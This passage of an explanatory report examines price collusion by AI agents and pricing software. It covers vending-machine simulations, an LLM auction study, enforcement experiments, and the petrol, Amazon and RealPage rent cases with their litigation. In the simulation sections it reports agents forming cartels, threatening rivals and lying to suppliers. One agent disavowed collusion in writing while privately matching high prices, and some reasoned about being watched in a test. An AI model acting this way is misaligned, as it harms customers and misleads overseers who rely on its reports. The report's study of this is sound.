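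Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Sellers of identical goods with equal costs also charge the same price when they compete, since nobody buys from the more expensive one. Competition in this market should push every price down to about 10, so the evidence for collusion depends on how far above 10 the prices were.

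Anthropic doesn't report those prices, the sellers' profits, the model behind the agents, the number of games, or whether the sellers kept to their price floors. The experiment is good evidence that agents will readily agree to fix prices, but it can't show how much the agreements would cost a buyer.

Anthropic links the collusion to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model tend to act alike in similar situations. In an unrelated experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their branch of the code the same name. But similarity can also destroy cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

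Agents that always make the same move can only reach mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so they would do best to cooperate. Similar agents are likely to choose alike, but they may both defect. In the study by Hansen and colleagues, identical programs tried the same prices at the same moments, which kept prices high. Anthropic's agents may have defected together because they knew the game was about to end, but the post gives no information about the number of rounds. If they had been sellers, their joint defection would have benefited buyers.

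### Cartels between vending machines

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has published more detailed observations. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the others.

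In an early cartel, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, including an older Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, into an agreement to charge $3.00 for water and $2.50 for other products, according to the website Claude World.

The table shows three later sets of Arena games. Its sources are Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and an account of the July games by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

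| Month in 2026 | Models | Games | Cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in every game |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Because five games are so few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is still weak evidence that the models differ, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if both were equally likely to form cartels.

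Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But this didn't explain the whole difference. Andon Labs found that, after adjusting for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice Opus 4.8's.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was larger. Opus 5 took part in or proposed cartels in all six of its games, while Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in four games and rejected it every time. The two models had different rivals, which could explain some of the change, but Opus 5.5's repeated refusals suggest that training can make a model much less likely to collude. Opus 5.5 still lied to its suppliers, in one case by inventing a history of lower prices, so its refusal to collude did not reflect a general commitment to honesty in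 business.

A refusal does not guarantee low prices either. The news site NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel, then reasoned privately that matching its competitors' higher prices would probably earn all of them the most. Its customers paid the higher price, but someone who read only the messages would have thought the agent was obeying competition law.

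### Why a promise to keep prices high breaks down

In the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement. According to Inc. Russia, Sol suggested that no one sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. After the others accepted, Sol lowered its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it penalise or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement that Sol had already broken. The management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on them.

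A simplified calculation shows why the agreement was so fragile. Suppose three sellers split the customers equally when their prices match, and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers when prices differ. Suppose also that a price change of a few cents doesn't affect total sales. The table gives a seller's daily profit per customer in the market.

| Situation | Profit per customer |
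|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $0.217 |
| The seller charges $2.14 and the others $2.15 | $0.640 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $0.213 |
| All three sell at cost | 0 |

Undercutting raises the seller's profit by 42 cents on the first day. If the others only match its new price, the seller loses a third of a cent each day after that compared with keeping the agreement. Those losses would take 127 days to add up to the initial gain. Each seller would then want to be the next to cut its price by another cent, and the floor would gradually disappear.

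But if the others respond by selling at cost, the seller that broke the agreement loses nearly 22 cents a day, and two days of this are enough to cancel its gain. Whether the same promise holds therefore depends on what the others do after a breach. They also have to be willing to carry out their threat, even though selling at cost hurts them as much as the seller they are punishing.

Some agents did try to enforce their agreements. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war when a rival charged less than the agreed price. In one message, it warned a competitor that the other two had much larger reserves and would outlast it. It then asked the competitor to restore its old prices and promised to keep its own prices steady. This message contains every part of a reward-punishment scheme, including a way to return to cooperation. In another case, Opus 4.8 accepted a proposal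 to coordinate, raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent, and soon noted that the collusion had "held perfectly".

Selling goods to rivals gave the agents another way to enforce price agreements. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 offered competitors discounted stock only if they kept their retail prices at a level it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 made a similar plan to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. A rival that breaks such an agreement loses its cheap supply as well as some of its sales.

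Suppose a seller in the example gets a discount of 20 cents a bottle as long as it charges $2.15. Its profit under the agreement rises to 28 cents per customer. If it cuts its price to $2.14 while it still has discounted stock, it gains 56 cents on the first day. When the others match the cut and the discount ends, it loses 7 cents a day, which cancels the gain after eight days instead of 127.

Even these arrangements become harder to sustain near the end of the game. The simulation lasts one year, and Opus 4.8 kept notes with titles such as "endgame_plan", so at least some agents knew the end was coming. With the discount in the example, the threat of later losses stops working about eight days before the end. Real shops seldom know when they will last face a rival, so their agreements could be more durable than those in the simulation.

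TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across all the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts don't show which model was least reliable, because they don't include how many truces each model made and kept. An agent that proposes cartels in every game has more agreements to break. A broken truce also doesn't necessarily help customers much, since a drink cost only one cent less after Sol and Opus 5 had both broken theirs.

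### An auction with an optional chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports on agents that could message both rivals and customers. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in an eight-round auction. In each round, buyers submitted sealed bids and sellers sealed asking prices. Each matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint between the bid and the ask. The instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit, explained how to send messages, and said that it could stay silent. They did not suggest that the agents coordinate.

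Sellers nonetheless used the channel to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 model scored the record of each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. It was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 51 per cent for o3, which was scoring games it had played in.

These scores measure what the agents wrote, not what buyers paid. In one game that scored 10, the evidence includes a message in which a seller with a cost of 65 proposed a minimum price of 66. A minimum so close to cost would hardly hurt buyers, although the same seller also proposed a minimum of 70. The post doesn't compare final prices with those in games without a chat channel, a comparison that would show whether the messages had any effect.

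The judge model also appears to have applied a broad definition of collusion. When agents could no longer write to others in the same role, some sellers made private arrangements with buyers. A seller run by Claude Opus 4 agreed with one buyer that it would ask for 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. They confirmed the plan six times. The low ask and high bid presumably improved their chances of being matched. Such an arrangement undermines a sealed auction and may shut out other traders, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in any ordinary sale. The judge model gave this game a score of 9, as high as many cases of sellers fixing prices together.

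The instructions may have made the agents less cautious. According to the instructions, each agent was "solely" an execution algorithm, and a separate system handled risk checks. An agent could reasonably infer that someone else was responsible for obeying the law. The post does not show whether the agents would have behaved differently if they had been told to comply with antitrust rules.

### A written ban and an enforced one

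In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. They used the type of market that Lin and colleagues had studied, in which firms choose how much to produce, and tested six combinations of models, some from different companies. They ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the agents faced no restrictions. In the second, their prompt prohibited collusion. In the third, a public set of rules specified penalties and ways for an offender to regain good standing, and software outside the agents looked for evidence of coordination and applied the penalties.

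Severe collusion occurred in half of the unrestricted runs. Prohibiting it in the prompt did not reliably reduce that share, while external enforcement reduced it to 5.6 per cent (5 of 90 runs). The prompt's ban was weak for the same reason as a cartel member's promise: the agents faced no penalty for breaking it.

A penalty, by contrast, makes collusion less profitable. In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, each firm earns about 0.115 more per period when both move from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price. If an enforcer detected this in one period out of ten, the fine would have to exceed 1.15, ten times the gain, to make collusion unprofitable on average. Detection is likely to be harder in real markets, because firms can hide messages and an enforcer has to estimate the competitive price.

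Penalties have not always worked, even in simulations, as the fines for the small DeepSeek-R1 sellers showed. The agents also have to notice the penalties and take them into account. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered possible penalties even when none were in place. In one case Andon Labs quotes, it declined to raise prices with a competitor because this was "risky and probably against the rules".

### Do the agents think they are playing a game?

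One objection to all of these simulations is that an agent might recognise that the market is simulated and treat price-fixing as a legitimate move, since there are no real customers to harm. The same agent might refuse to fix prices in a real market, just as a poker player who bluffs may be honest elsewhere.

The agents' reasoning partly supports this. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone might report it, then decided that the simulation permitted messages between competitors and that coordinating prices was a business strategy. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer, reasoning that customers were only part of the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers at Andon Labs accept that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that Vending-Bench is more useful for individual observations than for ranking models by reliability.

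But agents that recognise they are in a simulation don't always treat that as an excuse for price-fixing. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 similarly recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still proposed price floors and dividing products between sellers.

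Simulations could also make agents look better than they are. An agent that suspects a test may avoid collusion because it expects to be watched, and Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain. The thirty refusals by Opus 5.5 may have the same explanation, but they could equally reflect how it would behave in a real shop.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown current models can do so reliably. A model that mistakes a real market for a game could harm customers while believing that no one can get hurt. This is a good reason to take the simulations seriously, but it isn't evidence of how often models would make that mistake.

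According to notes on one of Petersson's talks, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, this uncertainty is one reason Andon Labs moved into real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Those businesses have real customers, but a test of collusion would also need competing sellers run by other agents. Researchers could investigate the question at lower cost by varying how realistic the same simulated market looks. If agents fixed prices less often when the customers seemed more real, the existing results would overstate the danger.

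## Pricing software in petrol, online retail and rented homes

Drivers, online shoppers and tenants already pay prices that software sets or recommends. Studying these markets avoids the question of whether a program responds to customers as if they were part of a game, but real markets are harder to study than simulated ones. A researcher can't force a petrol station to cut its price and watch how its rival responds, and usually doesn't know whether the station uses pricing software. Stations that buy software may also differ in other ways from those that don't. And if software raises prices, the reason might be that it weakens competition or that it estimates more accurately what customers will pay.

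### Finding the petrol stations that use software

Petrol stations in Germany must disclose their prices, so researchers and rivals can follow every change. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between the price of petrol and its cost to the station.

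Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers inferred it from four features of each station's pricing: how many times a day the price changed, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each feature, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers with the same title as the study, a station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two features came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional material suggests the software reached the market. Some stations will be misclassified, since a new manager could also start changing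 prices more often and responding faster.

Adopters may earn more for reasons unrelated to the software. An ambitious owner, for example, might buy the software and also improve the station. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that influences whether a station adopts but doesn't otherwise affect its margin. They chose the adoption decision of the brand's headquarters, which may help its stations with the cost of new technology. Since that decision isn't public either, they approximated it by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. The estimate therefore relies on stations that adopted because of their brand, not because of local circumstances. It would be too high if headquarters had simultaneously made other changes that raised margins.

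By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. A station earning 8 cents a litre would then earn 9.2 cents, so the pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage than the margin.

### What changes when every station adopts

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Better forecasts of demand should also have helped a station that was alone in its market, so this result suggests that the software changed how stations compete. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a duopoly, one adopter was not enough. Where all the stations adopted, Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did, which would turn a margin of 8 cents into about 11. (Earlier drafts of the study give lower figures.)

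After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Their responses to price increases didn't change. A fast response can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €40 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and sells another 150 litres an hour, so it earns €45.50 an hour until its rival responds. Once the rival matches the cut, both sell 500 litres an hour again and earn €35. If the rival takes eight hours to respond, the first station gains €44, which it loses after almost nine hours at the matched price. If the rival takes ten minutes, the station gains less than €1 and loses it within eleven minutes.

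Clark and Ershov compare this behaviour to trigger strategies and to price matching. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the programs learned to match price cuts or whether someone wrote the rule into them, but the timing of the increase in margins can help distinguish the two. A built-in rule should take effect as soon as both stations have installed the software, whereas agents that learn by trial and error first have to discover that undercutting is unprofitable, as the simulated Q-learners did over hundreds of thousands of periods. A long delay between adoption and higher margins would therefore suggest that the programs learned, but wouldn't prove it, because the adoption dates are estimates and managers may override a new program until they trust it. Managers may also be the ones who learn, by noticing that a rival now matches every cut.

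The two stations may not have chosen their software independently. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues could not observe which program each station used, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census to find out. If most stations in a market bought the same program, the higher margins would be weaker evidence about agents that learn separately.

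### A faster seller can soften competition on its own

Some online retailers can change their prices many times a day, while others do so much less often. Brown and MacKay (2023) documented these differences with high-frequency price data in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. They also built a model in which firms differ in how quickly they can change prices and can use rules that respond to rivals' prices. In this model, even simple rules can raise prices without collusion.

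The market that Hansen and colleagues used can illustrate the mechanism. Neither seller has any costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. Suppose one seller changes its price once a week and the other can respond within minutes. The table, calculated from the demand formula, shows the outcome when the slower seller knows the faster seller's pricing rule and sets its own price accordingly.

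| Faster seller's rule | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both set prices at the same time) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Charge whatever earns the most at the slower seller's current price | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.146 | 0.158 |
| Charge 0.10 less than the slower seller | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.147 | 0.216 |
| Charge the same as the slower seller | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

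In the second row, the faster seller sets its price at its best reply, which is 0.27 plus a third of the slower seller's price. If the slower seller raises its price by 3 cents, the faster one raises its own by 1 cent. The slower seller loses fewer customers than it would if its rival's price stayed the same, so it can profitably charge more.

The rule in the third row raises both prices by at least half, even though it sounds like fierce competition. The slower seller can't win customers back by cutting its price, because its rival will always be 10 cents cheaper. A cut would only lower both prices, so the slower seller does best to charge 0.70. This result requires the faster seller to commit to its rule, which it can do through software if it leaves the rule alone. Once the slower seller has set its price at 0.70, the faster one would earn 0.225 instead of 0.216 by charging 0.50, but a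 program that did this would give the slower seller a reason to lower its price next time.

None of these rules requires learning or a memory of past prices. The faster seller responds to a price cut without going further to punish the firm that made it, but its speed alone still makes buyers pay more. Brown and MacKay also show that such rules can lead firms to charge different prices and can make mergers raise prices by more. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article MacKay co-wrote, treats the harm from these rules as separate from collusion because it arises in markets where firms compete. The same effect might also explain part of the increase at German petrol stations, although a single fast station in a duopoly was not enough to raise margins there.

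### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use repricers, which are programs that set a seller's price by applying a fixed rule to a rival's price. These programs usually do not learn. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff found that sellers who started using one cut their prices by about 17 per cent and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent, so at this stage the software helped buyers.

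The companies that sell repricers then limited the price wars by adding "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff found that these strategies do lead competitors to charge more.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $15. Their programs take turns undercutting each other by a cent, with one cut every five minutes. The price would fall from $20 to $15 in less than two days and stay there. Now suppose that one program also returns to $20 every midnight. The other still charges a cent less than its rival, so it jumps to $19.99. The price then falls by about $2.90 before the next reset and averages about $18.60. The seller that resets loses some sales just after midnight, but the price stays above cost for both sellers.

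These cycles resemble those of the Q-learners in Klein's market with 25 prices, where one agent repeatedly ended the undercutting by raising its price. Klein's agents learned the pattern by trial and error, whereas people at the software companies designed this one. Researchers who stopped collecting data soon after sellers adopted repricers would see only the lower prices.

Sellers can cooperate on advertising as well as on price. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose programs choose both together. In its Amazon data, the use of algorithms is associated with lower prices where searching takes buyers a lot of time or effort. Cooperation could be the reason, because sellers that avoid outbidding each other for advertising have lower costs and may pass on some of the savings. Amazon would then earn less from the advertising it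 sells.

### One program for competing landlords

A separately trained agent has to learn how a rival responds, and what it learns may fail with a different rival. Software that several competitors share can avoid this problem. The vendor has data from all the landlords who use its software and can recommend rents to each, so their programs don't have to learn to cooperate.

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-pricing software to American landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, used confidential data about rental applications, new leases, renewals and expected occupancy to recommend rents to competing landlords. A third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), used data that landlords entered themselves. The department also alleged that built-in rules called guardrails overrode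 the model in ways that tended to raise rents, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings RealPage organised.

A landlord could still reject a recommendation and undercut the others, so sharing a program doesn't remove the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma, although a landlord that accepts recommendations automatically will rarely act on it.

RealPage denies wrongdoing. According to WTOP News' *Largest US landlord to pay $7 million to settle rent‑setting algorithm lawsuit* (2025), the company blames high rents on a housing shortage and argues that its software often recommends lower rents, because landlords maximise revenue by keeping apartments occupied. It also says that landlords use the software for fewer than 10 per cent of American rental homes and accept its recommendations less than half the time.

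The national share is a poor guide to particular markets, however. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports North Carolina's allegation that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

### Better forecasts or joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested RealPage's defence using rents and occupancy rates from apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. They used press releases, old industry surveys and social media profiles to infer which management companies used pricing software. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it.

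The software could affect rents by helping landlords respond to demand, or by recommending the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. The table shows how the two explanations' predictions differ.

| Situation | If the software only tracks demand better | If it maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Recession** | Users charge less than non-users and fill more apartments | Users charge more and fill fewer |
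| **Recovery** | Users charge more and fill fewer | Users charge more and fill fewer |
| **More neighbours use the same software** | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Users' rents rise and their occupancy falls |

During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used the pricing software charged lower rents and had higher occupancy than non-users with similar buildings in the same area. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The recession results are good evidence that the software responds better to demand, as RealPage claims.

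But in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. A landlord acting alone loses money when a tenant moves to a competitor. If the competitor uses the same software and the program maximises their joint profit, the move costs the group much less, so the program can recommend higher rents. The share of buildings that used the other company's software had no significant effect. Rising costs in a neighbourhood, rather than joint pricing, could also explain the higher rents and lower occupancy.

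Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities, then calculated what each apartment would have to cost the landlord for the observed rent to maximise profit. The answer depends on whether landlords maximise their own profit or their joint profit. Under the right assumption, the unexplained part of these costs should be unrelated to factors that affect landlords' markups but not their costs.

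The test favoured joint-profit maximisation among users of YieldStar and, separately, among users of LRO. It found no significant coordination between the two groups, which bought from different companies until RealPage acquired LRO in December 2017. The test was inconclusive for the merged company, which Calder-Wang and Kim consider consistent with RealPage's statement that it kept the two systems' data separate.

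They estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the average rent of a user's apartment in 2019, and that this affected about 4.2 million homes. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million homes comes to about $1.26 billion. They also applied an estimate from ten cities in 2019 to a later count of homes nationwide, so the total is only a rough guide.

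Calder-Wang and Kim say that they did not observe anyone coordinating and make no finding about the law. Their test shows only which of two models fits the rents better, and another explanation might fit better still. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change rents even if every landlord maximises its own profit. For instance, if all landlords learn that demand is stronger than they thought, each may raise its rents without cooperating.

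### How the case against RealPage ended

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. It accused them of agreeing to share confidential information and to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, arguing that other suppliers couldn't compete without collecting similar data.

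The Department of Justice's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, without a trial. The two sides proposed the settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted nothing, and under the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) the court made no finding of fact or law. North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the settlement.

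Under the settlement, RealPage can no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to calculate rents, apart from narrow exceptions. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and any models it later trains on such data may not distinguish between parts of the country at all. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

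These terms deal with recent confidential data, but competing landlords can still use the same model. If that model makes the same mistake for all of them, their rents may move together, as prices can when the sellers are language models with similar habits.

The department has also settled with Pinnacle and four other large landlords, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Pinnacle agreed in September 2026 to stop using software that relies on competitors' sensitive data. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

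Tenants won larger sums in a separate class action. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*, a court gave final approval in October 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. The money will be divided partly according to estimates that the software raised rents by 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the market. No court has ruled on whether these estimates are correct. The tenants' claims against RealPage continue.

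### Why the law needs an agreement

The Sherman Act's main rule against cartels, Section 1, applies to agreements between firms, so high prices alone don't break it. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, each firm has its own program and the firms exchange nothing except their public prices, so a court would find no agreement. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm which adopts such software on its own wouldn't violate competition law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result.

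The law focuses on communication partly because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price. It is also hard to prove what rule a human seller was following. Pricing software seems to make the rule easier to prove, since an authority can inspect and test the program, but inspection doesn't always settle the matter. Researchers who could read every entry in the Q-learners' tables still disagree about whether punishment keeps the learners' prices high.

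When landlords share pricing software, a court has more evidence to consider, because each landlord has signed a contract with the vendor. Lawyers describe the arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the contracts as the spokes. An ordinary contract with a supplier isn't price-fixing, so a prosecutor must also prove the rim of the wheel, an agreement between the competing landlords.

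Competitors can make the agreement that forms the rim without meeting in secret. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* summarises a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, the Department of Justice official in charge of criminal antitrust cases. In his view, firms may have made such an agreement if each took part understanding that the software would use that firm's confidential data to set competitors' prices. The Department of Justice made a similar argument in July 2026 about the landlord Willow Bridge, claiming that landlords who used RealPage's software understood that it would probably align their prices. That case also ended in a proposed settlement, so it didn't test the argument.

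Courts have accepted parts of this reasoning but disagree about how far it goes. Two appeals courts have ruled on hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels. In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case about Atlantic City casino-hotels to go ahead. According to Legal 500, the Atlantic City customers alleged that the hotels supplied current, confidential data, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. The allegations in the two cases differed, so the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. The Third Circuit found the claim plausible but did not decide whether it was true.

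If a court finds an agreement, it must then decide which legal standard to apply. Under the per se rule, price-fixing is illegal even without proof of harm. Under the rule of reason, the court examines the agreement's effect on competition, which makes a case longer and harder to win. In the tenants' case, the court chose the rule of reason. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: landlords had joined at different times, they hadn't communicated directly, they hadn't left every decision to the software, nothing enforced the arrangement, and this type of pricing was new. The Department of Justice has argued since 2023 that the per se rule can apply even if the software only recommends prices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026).

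Whether this law applies depends more on how firms share information than on how much customers pay. Margins at German petrol stations rose by almost 40 per cent where every station adopted pricing software. But if the stations bought the same program and it used only published prices, a case based on confidential data would fail. A seller that only responds faster than its rival neither shares information nor signs a contract with that rival. A landlord, however, could be sued over shared data even if its rents rose very little.

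### New state laws

State legislators have tried to make cases about shared software easier to bring. The governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, WTOP News reports. California has since passed a separate ban on monopolisation, enforceable from 2027, which could affect a vendor that dominates its market.

New York's law applies to both the companies that supply rent-setting software and the landlords who use it. It bans facilitating agreements between landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing software for that purpose. It also makes it illegal for a landlord to set rents knowingly or recklessly on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function".

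RealPage challenged the part about landlords, and on 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. Under the American constitution, a state can restrict such speech only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well. The court called its decision a "close call", but thought this restriction probably went too far because it didn't distinguish between public and confidential data. It would have stopped a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had only collected advertised rents and analysed them with software.

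The attorney general asked the court on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request later that month. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), published on 2 November, describes the block as still in place. The rest of the law remains in force, and the order doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

New Jersey passed its own law in July 2026, effective July 2027. It forbids landlords to pay for the services of a "coordinator" and forbids coordinators to facilitate agreements or parallel pricing among owners. Parallel pricing can occur without an agreement, so this law may reach further than the Sherman Act. But it applies only when a coordinator is involved, so it may not cover two landlords who use separate programs.

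### The agencies' positions in late 2026

Glad's speech raised the prospect of criminal charges over shared pricing software, whereas the Department of Justice's case against RealPage and the landlords was civil. In February 2026, the department and the Federal Trade Commission, the other national competition agency, asked whether businesses need new guidance on working with competitors. The agencies had withdrawn their previous guidance in 2024. Keller and Heckman's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026) notes that the agencies listed algorithmic pricing as a possible topic.

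Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in February 2026 into whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the CMA issued guidance on consumer law in March, under which a firm is fully responsible for what its AI agents do, even if another company supplied them. But the guidance doesn't make high prices illegal when there is no agreement.

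The European Commission said in March 2026 that it had a "large-scale exercise underway" on pricing algorithms, and it has said that at least one case is in preparation. The law firm Mayer Brown says the Commission doesn't need to show a formal agreement, because EU law also covers concerted practices and exchanges of information. This makes cases over shared pricing software easier to bring than in the United States. It is less clear that the broader law would help against sellers whose programs only observe each other's public prices.

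Some proposals would reach such sellers. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to a price cut with a trigger strategy. This test would still pass the faster seller that only gives its best reply to the slower seller's current price, because its program never retaliates. In a 2018 report, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, set out changes to consider if evidence of harm emerged. A firm that had broken competition law might have to prove that its algorithm didn't contribute, and the companies that supply the software might become liable too.

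## When cooperation between agents harms outsiders, and when it does not

Competition law is concerned with how a high price came about, but the price's effect can be calculated without settling whether the sellers agreed to anything. The calculation adds up the gains and losses for everyone, including people who take no part in the game. The two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues is a good place to start because its demand formula can also be used to calculate the buyers' gains and losses.

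### What high prices cost in the two-seller market

For this type of demand, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, calculate consumer surplus from the same terms that determine the firms' shares of customers:

consumer surplus = 0.25 × ln[ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ].

When both firms charge the competitive price of 1.473, consumer surplus is 0.715 per period. At the joint-monopoly price of 1.925, it falls to 0.327, so buyers lose 0.388. The firms' combined profit rises by 0.229, from 0.446 to 0.675.

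Most of what buyers lose goes to the firms, and the rest benefits no one. The table shows both amounts at the joint-monopoly price and at 1.775, the average price that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found among trained Q-learners. All changes are relative to the competitive price.

| Change per period | Both charge 1.775 | Both charge 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra paid by people who still buy | 0.251 | 0.330 |
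| Surplus lost by people who stop buying | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| **Buyers' total loss** | **0.270** | **0.388** |
| Profit the firms give up on lost sales | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| **Firms' total gain** | **0.198** | **0.229** |
| **Net loss to buyers and firms together** | **0.072** | **0.159** |

The first row is a transfer, because the extra money that buyers pay goes to the firms. The net loss consists of the second and fourth rows, which come from sales that no longer happen.

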